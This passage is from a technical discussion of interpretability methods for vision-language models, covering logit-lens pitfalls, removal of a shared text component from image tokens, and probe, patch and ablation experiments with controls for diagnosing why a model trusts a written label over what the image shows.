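The evidence that features for "6" are absent is incomplete. The researchers searched for features in the transcoders, which do not fully reproduce the original perceptrons. Their paper is also inconsistent, because its main text describes features for "6" as suppressed, while its supplement reports that they found none. Li and colleagues' reconstructions recovered extra legs from other models that answered incorrectly, so redrawing the hand from Gemma-3-4B's image tokens would be a useful check. A redrawn hand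 with six fingers would show that the search for features had missed something.

A reading can also fail because of the instrument. *When Language Overwrites Vision* attributes the commas and articles that the logit lens found in late image tokens to a component shared with text. To isolate this component, the researchers collected vectors for image captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for every text dataset they tried. They then removed these directions from each image vector v:

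cleaned vector = v − Σ ((v − m) · k) k

Here m is the average caption vector, and the sum runs over the leading directions k. The removal also improved linear probes for 80 kinds of objects throughout the language model.

Suppose the lens's top prediction for an image token is "teapot" at layer 15 and a comma at layer 27. The model may have erased the information about the teapot, or the shared text component may only be masking it. Comparing the score for "teapot" only with the scores for other object names, as VELens does with colors, should reduce this problem, because a comma can score higher than all the names without changing their order.

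The component may also affect how the model itself uses the evidence. Removing it from LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered the rate of invented objects in the model's descriptions from 9.2% to 6.7% on one benchmark.

False negatives can also occur in early layers. *iLens* (2026) used nonlinear computation to recover visual concepts from early image tokens where the linear methods it tested had found little.

### Separating the three explanations

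A probe, a patch and an ablation can together distinguish the three explanations for a wrong answer. Suppose a picture shows a teapot labeled LAMP, and the final margin of "teapot" over "lamp" is −3.0.

The researcher first checks whether a probe or reconstruction can recover the teapot. The researcher then replaces the image tokens that contain evidence of the teapot with tokens from a matching picture of a bowl labeled LAMP. Finally, the researcher restores the teapot tokens and disables the components that carry the word to the answer position.

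| Explanation | Probe or reconstruction | Margin with the bowl's tokens | Margin with the word's path silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | Finds no teapot, but works on similar pictures | Stays near −3.0 | Does not clearly favor "teapot" |
| Encoded but unused | Finds the teapot | Stays near −3.0 | Does not clearly favor "teapot" |
| Used but outweighed | Finds the teapot | Falls, for example to −5.5 | Rises, for example to +2.0 |

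The patch shows whether evidence was unused or was used but outweighed. If the margin falls from −3.0 to −5.5, the teapot's shape had been contributing 2.5 toward the right answer. The model outputs "lamp" both before and after the patch, so a researcher who counted only changed answers would miss this contribution.

The result may also be mixed, where the margin stays at −3.0 with the bowl's tokens but becomes positive when the researcher silences the word's path. In that case, the word probably kept the evidence of the teapot from affecting the answer. This is still an override, but the word blocked the evidence instead of outweighing it.

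Each step needs a control. Swapping in tokens from another picture of a similar teapot should leave the margin nearly unchanged, and silencing the same number of randomly chosen components should not bring back "teapot". The researcher should also try replacing image tokens outside the object.

To show that an override happens late in the model, the researcher has to repeat the interventions layer by layer. Even then, the layer where a patch corrects the answer may not be where the error began. Dai and colleagues interpret the range of layers where their patches worked as a window in which the model could still recover.
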